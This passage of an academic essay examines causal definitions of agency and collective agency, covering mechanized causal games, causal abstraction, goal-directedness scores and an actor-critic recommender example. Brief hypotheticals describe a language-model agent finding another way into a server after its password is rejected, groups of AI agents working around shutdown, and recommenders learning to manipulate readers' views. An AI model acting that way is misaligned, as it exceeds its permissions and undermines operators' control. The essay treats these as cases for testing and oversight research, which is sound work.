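The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's policy passes both checks, while the arrow from the ice fails the first.

Algorithm 2 uses these labels to identify the agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if one leads out of it. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. Algorithm 3 works in the opposite direction, starting from a diagram of a game and determining which mechanisms each policy should respond to.

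Kenton and colleagues use the method to check a proposal for safer recommendation systems. A system rewarded for clicks might push people towards extreme views because those views make clicks easier to predict. One suggested remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it gains nothing by changing the user's mind. But if engineers built that model from records of past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model's predictions, and therefore the system's policy. The system would then be adapting to its own influence on people. A diagram with mechanism variables shows this, while the usual diagram of the design shows no incentive to influence anyone.

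Their central theorem states that Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2 recovers the true game, given five assumptions:

- Each connected cluster of decisions and the utilities they lead to belongs to exactly one agent, and contains at least one of each.
- Every agent plays a best response in every situation, whatever the experimenter changes.
- An agent with several equally good policies always picks between them in the same order, so it never switches without a reason.
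- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way, and the agents know about it.

A simple proof shows that the procedure finds every decision. The experimenter makes every variable on a path from the decision to the utility copy the one before it, so that choosing 1 gives a utility of 1 and choosing 0 gives a utility of 0. The agent chooses 1. If the experimenter then reverses which choice gives the higher utility, the agent chooses 0. This change reveals the terminal arrow. Two further theorems show that Algorithm 2 undoes Algorithm 3 and that, for suitable graphs, Algorithm 3 undoes Algorithm 2.

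No real agent plays a best response in every situation, and few experimenters have so much control outside a computer simulation. Kenton and colleagues say weaker conditions are enough to find a decision. The model must include something the agent cares about enough, and the experimenter must be able to make changes that alter the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to. Under these conditions, though, the procedure may also mislabel some other variables as decisions.

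The assumption about clusters causes the most trouble for groups. When a person and a robot share one utility, as in a well-known model of machines that assist people, Algorithm 2 assigns all their decisions to a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error. The same error would occur with the two software agents choosing a file format if we drew their common payoff as a single variable.

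The procedure can also miss an agent. Suppose Ann's choice affects only Bob's payoff and Bob's choice affects only Ann's. Ann may still benefit from a policy that leads Bob to respond in a way she likes, as threats and promises do. The assumptions exclude this kind of planning, so Algorithm 2 treats her decision as an ordinary event.

### Agents relative to a goal

Jørgensen and colleagues take a utility function and a standard of rationality as given, rather than trying to discover the goal, and ask whether a system meets that standard. A utility function assigns a number to each combination of values of the object variables, but is not itself a variable in the graph. To explain why they leave it out, they describe two agents, one who wants more bicycles in the world and one who wants fewer. The two utilities are related logically, not causally, so it would be a mistake to draw them as separate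 variables that an experimenter could change independently.

A context is a setting of all the mechanisms except the system's own. A rationality relation specifies which policies are acceptable in each context. For best response, a policy s is acceptable in context c if

E[U | s, c] ≥ E[U | s′, c] for every other policy s′,

where E[U | s, c] is the expected utility of following s in that context. A system is an agent relative to a rationality relation and a utility function if its policy is acceptable in every context. The toy therefore fails as a seeker of cheese, because turning left is a best response when the cheese is on the left and not when it is on the right.

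The toy and the rock in the pipe do pass relative to a constant utility, one that is the same whatever happens, because every policy is then a best response. Jørgensen and colleagues connect this to an old result in inverse reinforcement learning (the study of how to infer goals from behaviour) that behaviour generally does not determine a unique reward.

To exclude such cases, they define a non-trivial agent as one that also behaves differently in at least two contexts, given the same information. The toy and the rock fail this condition because their behaviour never changes. But the condition does not exclude every system with a constant utility. A toy with a spring that stiffens in cold climates might turn left in Cairo and right in Oslo. If the model treats the climate as a mechanism, the toy's behaviour changes with the context, and both turns are best responses under a constant utility.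 The toy is then a non-trivial agent, although calling it one does not help predict which way it will turn.

Kenton and colleagues' second check would exclude it, because the spring responds to the cold even when turning has no effect. Under the 2026 definitions, we also have to look at the utility function, because calling a system an agent is informative only if some policies would fail to maximise the utility we attribute to it.

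### Scores for goal-directed behaviour

A definition that requires a best response in every context would exclude most real mice, so several researchers have proposed scores that allow for degrees of agency. Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018) use Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how far a system is pursuing a goal. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, stating an agent's objective should shorten the description of its behaviour. They object that this cannot work when the system makes only one choice between left and right, since the description is already as short as it can be. They also object that the score depends only on what the system actually does, so the rock's convenient shape raises its score.

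Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define goal-directedness within a causal model. A decision is goal-directed towards a given utility to the extent that one can predict it well by assuming it optimises that utility. The score is lowest for random choices and highest when the system always makes the uniquely best choice. The clockwork toy would therefore get a perfect score for seeking cheese as long as the cheese was on the left. One would have to move the cheese and measure again to find the mistake.

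Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise this definition using a maze that contains no cheese, where every route is equally good for getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score in such cases is zero, because the mouse cannot affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. This seems to me a minor problem, because a maze without cheese is a poor test of whether a mouse wants cheese.

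A low score can also result from a lack of ability, which matters more in practice. A language model may fail at a task because it cannot do it, or because it does not use the abilities it has. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) separate these two causes by estimating a model's capabilities in controlled settings, calculating the best behaviour possible with those capabilities, and comparing that with what the model does. Suppose a model looks up prices correctly nine times in ten and adds them up correctly nine times in ten. If its errors are independent, it should complete a task that requires one lookup and one addition about 81 percent of the time. A success rate of 50 percent would suggest that it is not fully using its abilities, unless the separate tests did not reveal some difficulty in combining the two steps.

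### Does agency depend on the observer?

All these tests require somebody to choose the variables and the goals to consider. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that agency itself is therefore relative to a frame of reference. They consider four conditions that an agent must meet, and argue that each depends on a prior choice:

- An agent has a boundary, but one can draw the boundary of a person feeling her way with a stick so that it includes the stick or leaves it out.
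- An agent is the source of its actions, but Kenton and colleagues' own method gives different answers for different sets of variables. If the modeller omits the true utility, the algorithm labels its causes as utilities.
- An agent has a goal, but one can say of a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees that its goal is to set the room to 20 degrees.
- An agent adapts, but a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs adapts only if one counts any change of output as adaptation.

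Rajcic and Søgaard similarly conclude that a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system, because it is hard to say exactly what a goal is. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese or an end to its hunger, and a tennis player might want to win or to win quickly.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) rejects the frame-dependent view because that view would make agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. Some people will dislike that consequence, but it gives no reason to think that Abel and colleagues are wrong.

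A better reply is that an answer can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A train's speed depends on what we measure it against, but once we agree to measure it against the platform, we can be wrong about it. Similarly, once a modeller has chosen the variables, the interventions and the utility, an experiment can show that the toy does not seek cheese. An experiment can also show that the broken thermostat does not have the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees. If somebody altered the heating so that the same output warmed the room to 25 degrees, a system with that goal would change its output, but the broken thermostat would not.

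Some frames also predict better than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power might be developed into a principle for choosing between them. Further experiments can settle many of Rajcic and Søgaard's ambiguities. For example, swapping one piece of cheese for another can show whether a mouse wants that particular piece. No finite number of experiments will exclude every rival goal, because two goals can predict the same behavior in every situation tested and different behavior in the next. But people who run an AI system can still test the changes whose effects they most need to predict, such as withdrawing a permission or blocking a route to its goal.

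Sometimes no single frame predicts best. Kenton and colleagues describe one learning program as two agents in a detailed model and as one agent in a coarser model, and regard both descriptions as accurate. Defending such a claim requires a way to check that the coarser model agrees with the detailed one about the effects of interventions.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object to the amount of computation required, and this objection is harder to answer for groups. They imagine two mice looking for the same cheese. If one mouse sees the other move away from it, she has to work out whether he is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and he may be reasoning about her in the same way. The work needed to solve such games can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Testing for agents can also take many experiments. With twenty variables that can each take two values, checking one pair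 by Kenton and colleagues' basic method can mean setting the other eighteen in 262,144 different ways, although they note that more efficient methods exist. A model that replaces the group with one agent could avoid much of this work, if it still gave the right answers.

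## The causal criterion for a collective agent

A one-agent model of a group is useful only if it predicts the same effects of interventions as the detailed model, and simplified models often fail to do this. Doctors once thought that total cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease, but diets that raised it increased the risk in some experiments and reduced it in others. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) traces the conflict to the variable itself. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, and according to the medical consensus the paper cites, LDL raises the risk while HDL lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects, so a model that contains only the total cannot predict what raising it will do.

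### When a simple model can replace a detailed one

Suppose two radiators heat two rooms. Each kilowatt from the first radiator warms the north room by 2 degrees and the south room by 1, and each kilowatt from the second does the reverse. In a simpler model with only two variables, average power and average warming, the average warming is three times the average power.

We can check the simple model with the radiators set to 3 and 1 kilowatts. The north room warms by 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 degrees and the south room by 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, so the average is 6. In the simple model, the average power is 2 kilowatts, so the average warming is 3 × 2 = 6. The two models give the same average however we divide the power, because every kilowatt adds a total of 3 degrees across the two rooms. The division would matter if the second radiator stood by an open window and warmed each room by only half a degree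 per kilowatt. Settings of 3 and 1 would then give an average of 5 degrees, while settings of 1 and 3 would give 3, so average power would have the same defect as total cholesterol. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a model of averages works for any linear system in which every cause adds the same total to the effects.

The comparison uses two translations. A value mapping, τ, turns detailed outcomes into simple ones, here by averaging. An intervention mapping, ω, turns detailed interventions into simple ones, so that "set the radiators to 3 and 1" becomes "set the average to 2". *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes the requirement that intervening on the detailed model and translating the outcome should give the same result as translating the intervention and running the simple model. If this holds for every allowed intervention, Rubenstein and colleagues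 call the simple model an exact transformation of the detailed one. Causal abstraction is the general name for such relations.

Whether a simple model can replace a detailed one depends on which interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern imagine 99 voters in three groups of 33, where members of the same group respond to campaign advertisements with the same probabilities. A model that tracks only the three group totals can still correctly predict the effect of running an advertisement. But no intervention in that model corresponds to forcing a single voter to vote yes, because fixing one vote does not fix the group's total.

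### The definition for groups

Jørgensen and colleagues extend causal abstraction to mechanized models, so that the simple model can contain one agent where the detailed model contains several. They call the simple model a mechanized abstraction of the detailed one. One of their smaller examples is the file-format game, in which two agents share a payoff of 1 for both choosing the old format (0), 2 for both choosing the new one (1) and 0 for a mismatch. To compare the pair with a single agent, the modeller specifies three things:

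1. The variable alignment assigns to each high-level variable the detailed variables it stands for. No detailed variable can belong to two high-level variables, but the modeller may leave some out. In the example, one decision D* stands for both agents' choices, and one payoff U* stands for their common payoff.
2. The value mappings τ translate outcomes. If the first agent chooses 0 and the second chooses 1, then D* has the value (0, 1). The payoff stays as it is.
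3. The intervention mappings ω translate interventions on mechanisms, which here are the two policies and the table of payoffs. Fixing both agents' policies at 1 becomes fixing the single agent's policy at (1, 1), and a change to the pair's table becomes the same change to the single agent's table.

The one-agent model is a mechanized abstraction if

P(τ(V); y) = P*(V*; ω(y)) for every intervention y that ω translates.

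V stands for the object variables of the detailed model and V* for those of the one-agent model. The left side is the set of probability distributions that the detailed model allows for the translated outcomes after intervention y, with one distribution for each solution. The right side is the corresponding set for the one-agent model. If we change something about the group, let its members settle on their policies and translate the result, we must get exactly the possibilities that the one-agent model gives for the translated change. The two models must also agree when nobody intervenes.

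The strong version adds that every setting of every high-level mechanism must be the translation of some intervention on the detailed model. For example, there must be an experiment on the real pair that shows what the single agent would do if the old format paid 5.

As Jørgensen and colleagues apply the framework, a group is a collective agent when such an abstraction exists and the high-level decision that represents the group belongs to an agent, meaning that it responds rationally to some utility function in every context. They don't state this as a numbered definition. Whether a group qualifies depends on that utility function, the standard of rationality and the two translations. The high-level decision need not combine every member's decision. In their actor-critic example, the simple model leaves out one of the two members.

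### Why a shared goal is not enough

Two best-responding agents can settle on either (0, 0) or (1, 1), while a single agent would always choose (1, 1). The left side of the equation therefore contains two distributions and the right side contains one, so the pair is not a collective agent under these translations.

The same pair passes if its members reason differently. Under what Jørgensen and colleagues call first-mover rationality, an agent has beliefs about which other variables are agents and what they want. It works out how those agents would best respond to each of its options, then chooses the option that leads to the best result for itself. In the file-format game, the first agent expects its partner to match its choice, giving them a payoff of 1 if it chooses 0 and 2 if it chooses 1. It therefore chooses 1, whatever its partner is currently doing. The second agent reasons the same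 way, so the detailed model has the single solution (1, 1), as the one-agent model does. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the one-agent model is then a strong mechanized abstraction of the pair.

That conclusion needs a condition about ties, because the strong version covers every possible table of payoffs. Suppose both formats are equally good, and the agents get a payoff of 1 for matching and 0 otherwise. Each first mover expects 1 from either choice. If the first agent chooses format 0 and the second chooses format 1, they get nothing, which a single agent controlling both choices would never allow. Giving both agents the same habit only partly solves the problem. Two copies of a program that always prefers the lower number would succeed here, but if the payoff came from choosing different numbers, both would choose 0 and fail. The agents need a common way of selecting a joint plan.

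Ties can also make the definition too strict. When the formats are equally good, two best-responding agents have two equilibria, both optimal. The pair still doesn't meet the definition, because Jørgensen and colleagues represent policies as functions, and a single agent whose policy is a function of the payoffs has only one solution. If they used relations instead, as Hammond and colleagues did earlier, the single agent could be indifferent between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the two models would match.

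Changing the agents' surroundings can make them act as one agent, just as changing their reasoning can. Suppose engineers install a file converter, so that mismatched files are worth 1.5 instead of 0. Two best-responding agents can no longer get stuck on the old format, because either would gain by switching alone, from 1 to 1.5, and the other would then gain by following, from 1.5 to 2. The only equilibrium is (1, 1). When agents share a payoff, the best joint choice is always an equilibrium, since neither agent can improve on it alone. If there is only one equilibrium, it must therefore be the best joint choice. A best-responding pair thus acts as one agent for every shared-payoff table with a single equilibrium, but not for the original table.

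People who build groups of AI agents therefore can't tell whether a group will act as one agent just from whether its members have the same objective. In the actor-critic example, neither member maximises the reward that the two pursue together.

### Changing one member

For the file-format pair, the mapping ω translates only settings of both policies together, so the equation does not cover changes to one member alone. The definition, as applied here, therefore does not test whether a group can cope with losing a member, as the agents repairing a program might when someone switches off their tester.

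Suppose a fault locks the second agent into the old format. A single agent that controlled both choices and knew about the fault would use the old format for the other choice as well, and get 1. The best-responding pair does exactly this, because the first agent matches its partner. In the first-mover pair, the first agent still believes that its partner will follow, so it chooses the new format and the pair gets 0. The pair that passes the test therefore copes worse with a broken member than the pair that fails it. (If the first mover learned about the fault and stopped treating its partner as an agent, it would match too.)

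A modeller can include the loss of a member by adding a variable to both models for whether each member is working. The one-agent model then has to predict how the group responds to the loss. Anyone who wants to know whether a group of AI agents will work around a shutdown needs this version of the test.

### When the translation does all the work

The most serious weakness of the definition is that it hardly restricts the translation ω. The combined staff of two rival ferry companies, for example, should not count as one agent. Suppose that when fuel prices rise, one company cuts its fares to keep its customers and the other cancels sailings. A modeller who can choose any translation may turn "fuel prices rise" into "the combined group now wants low fares on the first company's boats and fewer sailings by the second", and the one-agent model then matches what both companies did. The same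 method works every time, whether the event is a new port fee or a storm, because the translation already contains the answer. The model would not help predict the response to an event that the modeller had not yet observed.

Beckers and Halpern found similar problems in the definition by Rubenstein and colleagues. We can picture one of their examples as two machines with two lamps each. In the first machine, one lamp controls the other, while the lamps in the second machine are independent. Suppose we may intervene on the first machine only by switching the controlling lamp, and on the second only by switching both lamps together. If ω may translate "switch the controlling lamp on" into "switch both lamps on", each machine counts as an exact transformation of the other. With agents in place of lamps, the definition would not distinguish a leader and a follower from two agents who receive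 the same orders from outside.

The 2026 definition excludes this trick because each part of ω must translate interventions on the variables behind D* into interventions on D* only. But it allows the translation for the ferry companies, as long as the modeller puts all the outside circumstances into one high-level variable for what the group wants.

Leaving ω undefined for most interventions also makes the test easier. If ω translates nothing, the two models have to agree only when nobody intervenes. As *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) observes, a translation can then rearrange equally probable values, even if the rearrangement has no causal meaning. The strong version helps if we also require a non-trivial agent. The one-agent model must then contain at least two situations in which the agent behaves differently, and real interventions on the group must produce both. But the modeller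 still chooses these situations and needs only two.

Beckers and Halpern address this by deriving ω from τ. A detailed intervention corresponds to a simple one only if τ maps the detailed states it leaves possible onto exactly the states that the simple one leaves possible. Setting both radiators fixes the average power, so it has a simple counterpart, but setting only one leaves the average open, so it has none. This method does not carry over directly to mechanized models, because in those models τ translates what happens, while ω translates the rules behind it. For example, we can know how to describe the ferries' sailings in simpler terms without knowing which change in the group's wants corresponds to a rise in fuel prices.

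### The same problem inside neural networks

Philosophers of computation have known about a version of this problem for decades. An early proposal was that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping from its states to the computation's states preserves the steps. With enough freedom in choosing the mapping, one could label the successive states of a bucket of water warming in the sun as the steps of a chess program. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recount that such "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that the criteria had to be stricter. They propose causal abstraction, which requires the mapping to preserve the effects of interventions as well. They acknowledge that this raises the question of which mappings to allow.

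Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that interventions alone do not solve the problem. They study methods for finding out which algorithm a neural network has learned. A researcher trains an alignment map, which locates the algorithm's intermediate steps in the network's internal activity. She then copies the relevant part of the activity from a run on one input into a run on another, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most researchers restrict the map to linear functions. Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

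- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as there are for text.
- No layer of the network loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Their experiments suggest that the last assumption matters less in practice than in the proof. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and a language model must name the recipient. The algorithm under test has one intermediate step, which records the order of the names. Only the larger models learned the task. Yet with a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm fitted models of every size perfectly before training, when their weights were random. A small network with random weights also scored over 80 percent on a different task,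 comparing pairs of objects.

Sutter and colleagues measured these scores on examples they had not used to train the map. Success on new examples of the same kind is therefore not enough to show that the network uses the algorithm, since a sufficiently powerful map can do much of the computation itself. The complexity of the map was more informative. For the largest language model, linear maps scored almost perfectly only after full training, and simpler non-linear maps became sufficient as training went on. Even with a flexible map, one algorithm for the comparison task stayed near 50 percent, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map's limited capacity.

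Their theorem is about neural networks and does not apply directly to groups of agents, but ω can go wrong in a similar way. A powerful enough ω could predict what the group will do after each intervention, then give the imaginary single agent a utility function for which that behavior is best. The one-agent model would pass even on new interventions, although the supposed goal contributed nothing to the predictions. This is a practical risk because Jørgensen and colleagues use a neural network to learn ω in their simulation of voting countries.

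### Restrictions from context

Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves some freedom in choosing ω, and write that any further restrictions must come from "context-specific considerations rather than being part of the definition". This is a good answer for many groups. In the file-format game, the payoffs mean the same thing in both models, so the only sensible translation leaves them unchanged. An accountant can calculate how a rise in fuel prices affects a ferry company's profit, so there is little room to invent a new goal for the company after the fact.

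The answer is weakest for the groups that most worry AI safety researchers. If several language-model agents develop a common goal that nobody gave them, nobody knows in advance how changing one agent's instructions should change the group's goal. The experimenter has to learn this translation, ω, from the group's behaviour, and a flexible ω can mislead when it is learned this way.

Geiger and colleagues argue that questions about admissible mappings are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction, which suggests a better test for groups too. An experimenter could infer a group's goal from how it responds to one kind of change, then use that goal to predict how it responds to another. Suppose a group's responses to changes in its deadline make it appear to want to finish a repair quickly. If the same goal, with no new fitting, also predicts what the group does when someone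 withdraws its access to a server, the goal explains something that a list of translations could not. It would also help to compare the one-agent model with an equally flexible model that predicts the group's behaviour directly, without positing an agent. If the direct model does as well with fewer assumptions, there is little reason to speak of a collective agent.

### Collective agency as a matter of degree

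Hardly any real group will satisfy the equation exactly. Rubenstein and colleagues suggested requiring the two sides to be only approximately equal, since a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be more useful than an accurate but complicated one. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) develops this idea, starting from Beckers and Halpern's stricter definition because exact transformations are "arguably too flexible". Approximation makes collective agency a matter of degree, so the smaller the error of the best one-agent model, the closer the group is to being a collective agent.

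Calculating the error requires a measure of the distance between a prediction and what happened. Jørgensen and colleagues use the mean squared error in their simulation, and suggest that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares whole probability distributions, may suit other applications. The choice can matter. Suppose a committee tosses a coin each year to decide whether to spend nothing or 10 million euros. The single prediction with the lowest mean squared error is 5 million, which the committee never spends. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the committee's behaviour from that prediction is infinite, because the prediction assigns zero probability to everything the committee does.

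The experimenter also has to decide how often each intervention occurs in the test. Suppose that both agents in the best-responding pair currently use the new format, and that each switches only if it would gain by switching alone. The old format has a payoff of 1, and the experimenter varies the payoff of the new one. A single agent would switch to the old format whenever the new format's payoff was below 1, but the pair stays with the new format as long as its payoff is above 0. For the same pair, the one-agent model is wrong half the time if the experimenter draws the new payoff uniformly from between 0 and 2, but only about 9 percent of the time if she draws it uniformly from between 0.9 and 2.

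Another option is to keep the equation exact and accept a less rational agent. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest, for example, a standard that accepts any policy within some small amount ε of the best. In the original file-format game, an agent that accepts anything within 1 of the best would accept (0, 0) as well as (1, 1), but not a mismatch. If relations describe its policy, its solutions are exactly those of the best-responding pair, which would then count as one imperfectly rational agent. But no single tolerance works for every table. If the new format were worth 10, the agent would need a tolerance of at least 9 to accept the old one, and in the original game an agent with that tolerance would also accept mismatched files.

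A low error means little if the group hardly responds to anything, because predicting no change would be just as accurate. A low average can also hide errors in the cases that matter most. A one-agent model might correctly predict a group's response to thousands of small changes in its workload but be wrong about the one attempt to shut the group down. An operator who cares about shutdown has to give such attempts enough weight in the test, or check the largest error as well as the average.

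## Two formal results drawn from the criterion

Jørgensen and colleagues use their definition to prove two propositions. One is that two programs with different objectives can act together as a single agent with an objective that neither program has. The other gives conditions under which a group cannot be a non-trivial agent, meaning one that behaves differently in at least two situations given the same information.

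### An actor and a critic

The first result concerns actor-critic learning, a common form of reinforcement learning with two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose a news site uses such a program to choose between a calm article (action 0) and an alarming one (action 1). The article leaves the reader either calm (state 0) or agitated (state 1), which affects whether they click on something else. The reward is 1 if they click and 0 otherwise.

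The actor's utility is Y, the critic's prediction for the chosen article. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward, so the critic does best when its predictions are accurate. Neither utility directly rewards clicks. If a fault made the critic predict a click every time, the actor would get maximum utility even if nobody clicked. The critic could get a perfect score with a reader who never clicks by predicting no clicks. Yet when the actor and critic learn together, they get clicks, and if agitated readers click more, they show articles that agitate people.

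### Why the single-agent test misses this

A safety engineer would like to spot this danger in a diagram of the design. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a test for diagrams with one agent. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if it could gain by controlling that variable as a means to its utility. It can have this incentive only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from its decision to its utility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains the idea by asking whether the choice would matter if the agent could choose its influence on the variable separately from its influence on everything else.

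No path from the actor's decision to its utility goes through the reader's mood, because that utility depends on which article the actor shows and what the critic predicts for that article. The critic's predictions affect its own utility through Y, and that path bypasses the reader too. By this test, neither part has an incentive to influence the reader. Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano used an actor-critic system in 2019 to question this kind of analysis, and that his diagram treated only the critic as an agent.

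They reply that the diagram is wrong because the actor is also an agent, and that the test does not apply to diagrams with two agents. Adding the policies as variables shows a response that the test does not detect. If alarming articles stop agitating people, the critic changes its predictions, and the actor changes its choice in response. But if an experimenter holds the predictions fixed, the actor does not respond to the reader's mood, so studying the actor under that condition cannot reveal the pair's joint response.

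Kenton and colleagues also drew a coarser diagram with a single agent, whose action affects the state and, through it, the reward. In this diagram, the reader's mood lies on the path to the reward, so the test finds the incentive that it missed in the detailed diagram. They considered the coarser diagram accurate but did not prove that it was.

### How Proposition 17 resolves the puzzle

Jørgensen and colleagues prove this in Proposition 17. Their one-agent model keeps the action, the state and the reward, and leaves out the critic's predictions and both utilities. The translations between the two models change nothing, so "the alarming article agitates 80 percent of readers" means the same in both.

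Let s₀ and s₁ be the chances that the reader is agitated after the calm and the alarming article, and let r₀ and r₁ be the chances that a calm and an agitated reader click. The expected reward of action a is

(1 − sₐ) × r₀ + sₐ × r₁.

A prediction has the smallest average squared error when it equals the expected reward, so an ideal critic predicts each action's expected reward, and the actor picks the action with the larger prediction. A single agent that maximised clicks would compare the same two numbers and make the same choice. By Proposition 17, the one-agent model is a strong mechanized abstraction of the pair, meaning that it matches the effects of every translated intervention and that real interventions can produce all its situations. By the same proposition, the model's agent plays a best response with the reward as its utility.

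For example, suppose calm readers click with probability 0.2 and agitated readers with probability 0.9. Suppose also that the calm article agitates 30 percent of readers and the alarming article agitates 80 percent. The calm article's expected reward is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41, and the alarming article's is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76, so both models choose the alarming article. The table compares this case with two interventions.

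| | Calm article | Alarming article | Actor and critic choose | Single agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.41 | 0.76 | alarming | alarming |
| Alarming article agitates only 10 percent | 0.41 | 0.27 | calm | calm |
| Original moods, but calm readers click with probability 0.9 and agitated readers with 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.34 | calm | calm |

The last row also shows that the pair has no lasting preference for agitated readers. Once agitation costs clicks, the pair avoids it.

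Unlike the policies of the two agents choosing a file format, these two policies do not form a loop. The critic's policy depends only on the probabilities, and the actor's depends only on the critic's, so there is only one solution. (Both models also break ties in favour of action 1. If they broke ties differently, they would disagree whenever the two articles were equally good.)

But the missing loop is partly a modelling choice. The critic's utility depends only on its prediction for the article the actor shows. If the actor always shows the calm article, a critic that predicts 0.41 for that article and 0 for the alarming one has the smallest possible average error, and the actor has no reason to switch. The two are then in a Nash equilibrium with an expected reward of 0.41, although 0.76 is available. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude this outcome by specifying a critic whose predictions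 are correct for both actions, including one the actor never takes. Real learning programs approximate such a critic by occasionally trying every action. Proposition 17 therefore applies to a pair that has explored enough, but it can fail if the two only play best responses to each other.

### Changes to the critic

The one-agent model has no variable for the critic, so the intervention mapping cannot translate changes made to the critic. If an engineer fixes the critic's predictions at 0.9 for the calm article and 0.1 for the alarming one, the actor shows the calm article, although the alarming one would still get more clicks. The single agent in the one-agent model would show the alarming article.

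This is consistent with Proposition 17, which covers changes to the reader's moods, the chances of a click and the choice of article. But it means that the prediction "the pair pursues clicks" is safe only for those changes. Predicting what will happen if an attacker corrupts the critic, or if a developer replaces it, requires the detailed two-agent model.

Something similar happens without tampering when training ends. If the developers freeze the critic's predictions at 0.41 for the calm article and 0.76 for the alarming one, the actor keeps showing the alarming article even after it has stopped agitating most readers. The expected reward is then 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the calm article. The pair therefore behaves as one agent that seeks clicks only while it is still learning.

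### Why fixed rules rule out a non-trivial agent

Proposition 16 concerns groups whose members, like the frozen actor and critic, no longer respond to changes around them. It takes a one-agent model that is a strong mechanized abstraction of the group, and it assumes two further things:

1. Each member whose decision forms part of the group's decision follows a fixed rule, which stays the same whatever anyone changes elsewhere.
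2. The one-agent model's description of the group's inputs loses no information, so different inputs always have different descriptions.

The group is then not a non-trivial agent.

The argument compares any two situations in the one-agent model, such as high and low fuel prices for a group of ships' autopilots. Because the abstraction is strong, each situation corresponds to some intervention on the real group. The autopilots follow the same rules in both, so given the same detailed inputs (position, wind, orders) they act in the same way, or with the same probabilities. Since the simpler description loses nothing, an observer who knows the described inputs also knows the detailed ones. The group's behaviour given the described inputs is therefore the same in both situations. The one-agent model must match the real group, so its agent also behaves the same in both. Since this holds for any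 two situations, the agent always behaves the same way given the same information.

Without the second assumption, an observer can mistake a change in an agent's input for a change in its rule. For example, a sensor reports the water level X at a floodgate as 0, 1 or 2, and the gate closes only when X = 2. The observer's log records 0 as "dry" and both 1 and 2 as "wet". In summer, every "wet" entry is a 1 and the gate stays open. In winter, every "wet" entry is a 2 and the gate closes. Judging by the log, the gate seems to have learned a new response to the same information, even though its rule has not changed. The assumption is stricter than necessary, since merging two levels would do no harm if the gate responded to both in the same way.

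The second assumption, as Jørgensen and colleagues state it, also has a gap. It covers only the inputs that appear in the one-agent model, but the proof requires that model to include every input used by the members' rules. The actor-critic pair is a counterexample if we redraw it so that the actor reads the critic's predictions as an input. The actor then follows a fixed rule of choosing the article with the higher number. The one-agent decision stands for the actor's decision alone, so only the actor's rule has to be fixed. The one-agent decision has no inputs in its model, so no description of its inputs can lose information. Both assumptions therefore hold as written, yet the single agent changes its choice of article when the reader's moods change.

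To fix this, the one-agent model must include everything the members' rules use, such as messages, shared files and memory. This requirement makes the proposition much harder to apply to AI agents.

### Do frozen weights amount to a fixed rule?

Suppose someone asks a language-model agent to copy files to a server, and the server rejects the agent's password. The agent reads the error message and finds another way in. Its weights, the numbers developers set in training, don't change, but whether its rule has changed depends on what we mean by a rule.

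The error message changed the agent's rule if the rule is how the agent copies files, but not if it is the mapping from everything the model has read to what it writes next. That mapping is fixed, because the same text always gives the same probabilities. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) defines adaptation much as Kenton and colleagues define agency, and describes language-model agents as adapting to what they observe.

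One might hope that the mathematics of language models would settle the matter, but it supports both descriptions. A language model consists of many blocks, each with an attention layer, which gathers information from the text so far, and then an ordinary neural network. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that a block reading a word with its context gives the same output as a block reading the word alone with suitably changed weights. If the attention layer gives the vector a without the context and a′ with it, and W is the first weight matrix of the neural network, the smallest change to W that works is

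ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Using single numbers in place of vectors, suppose W is 3 and the context raises the attention layer's output from 2 to 4. The next step computes 3 × 4 = 12. Without the context, a weight of 6 would give the same result, since 6 × 2 = 12. An observer who saw only the 12 could not tell whether the step had received new information (an input of 4) or applied a new rule (a weight of 6).

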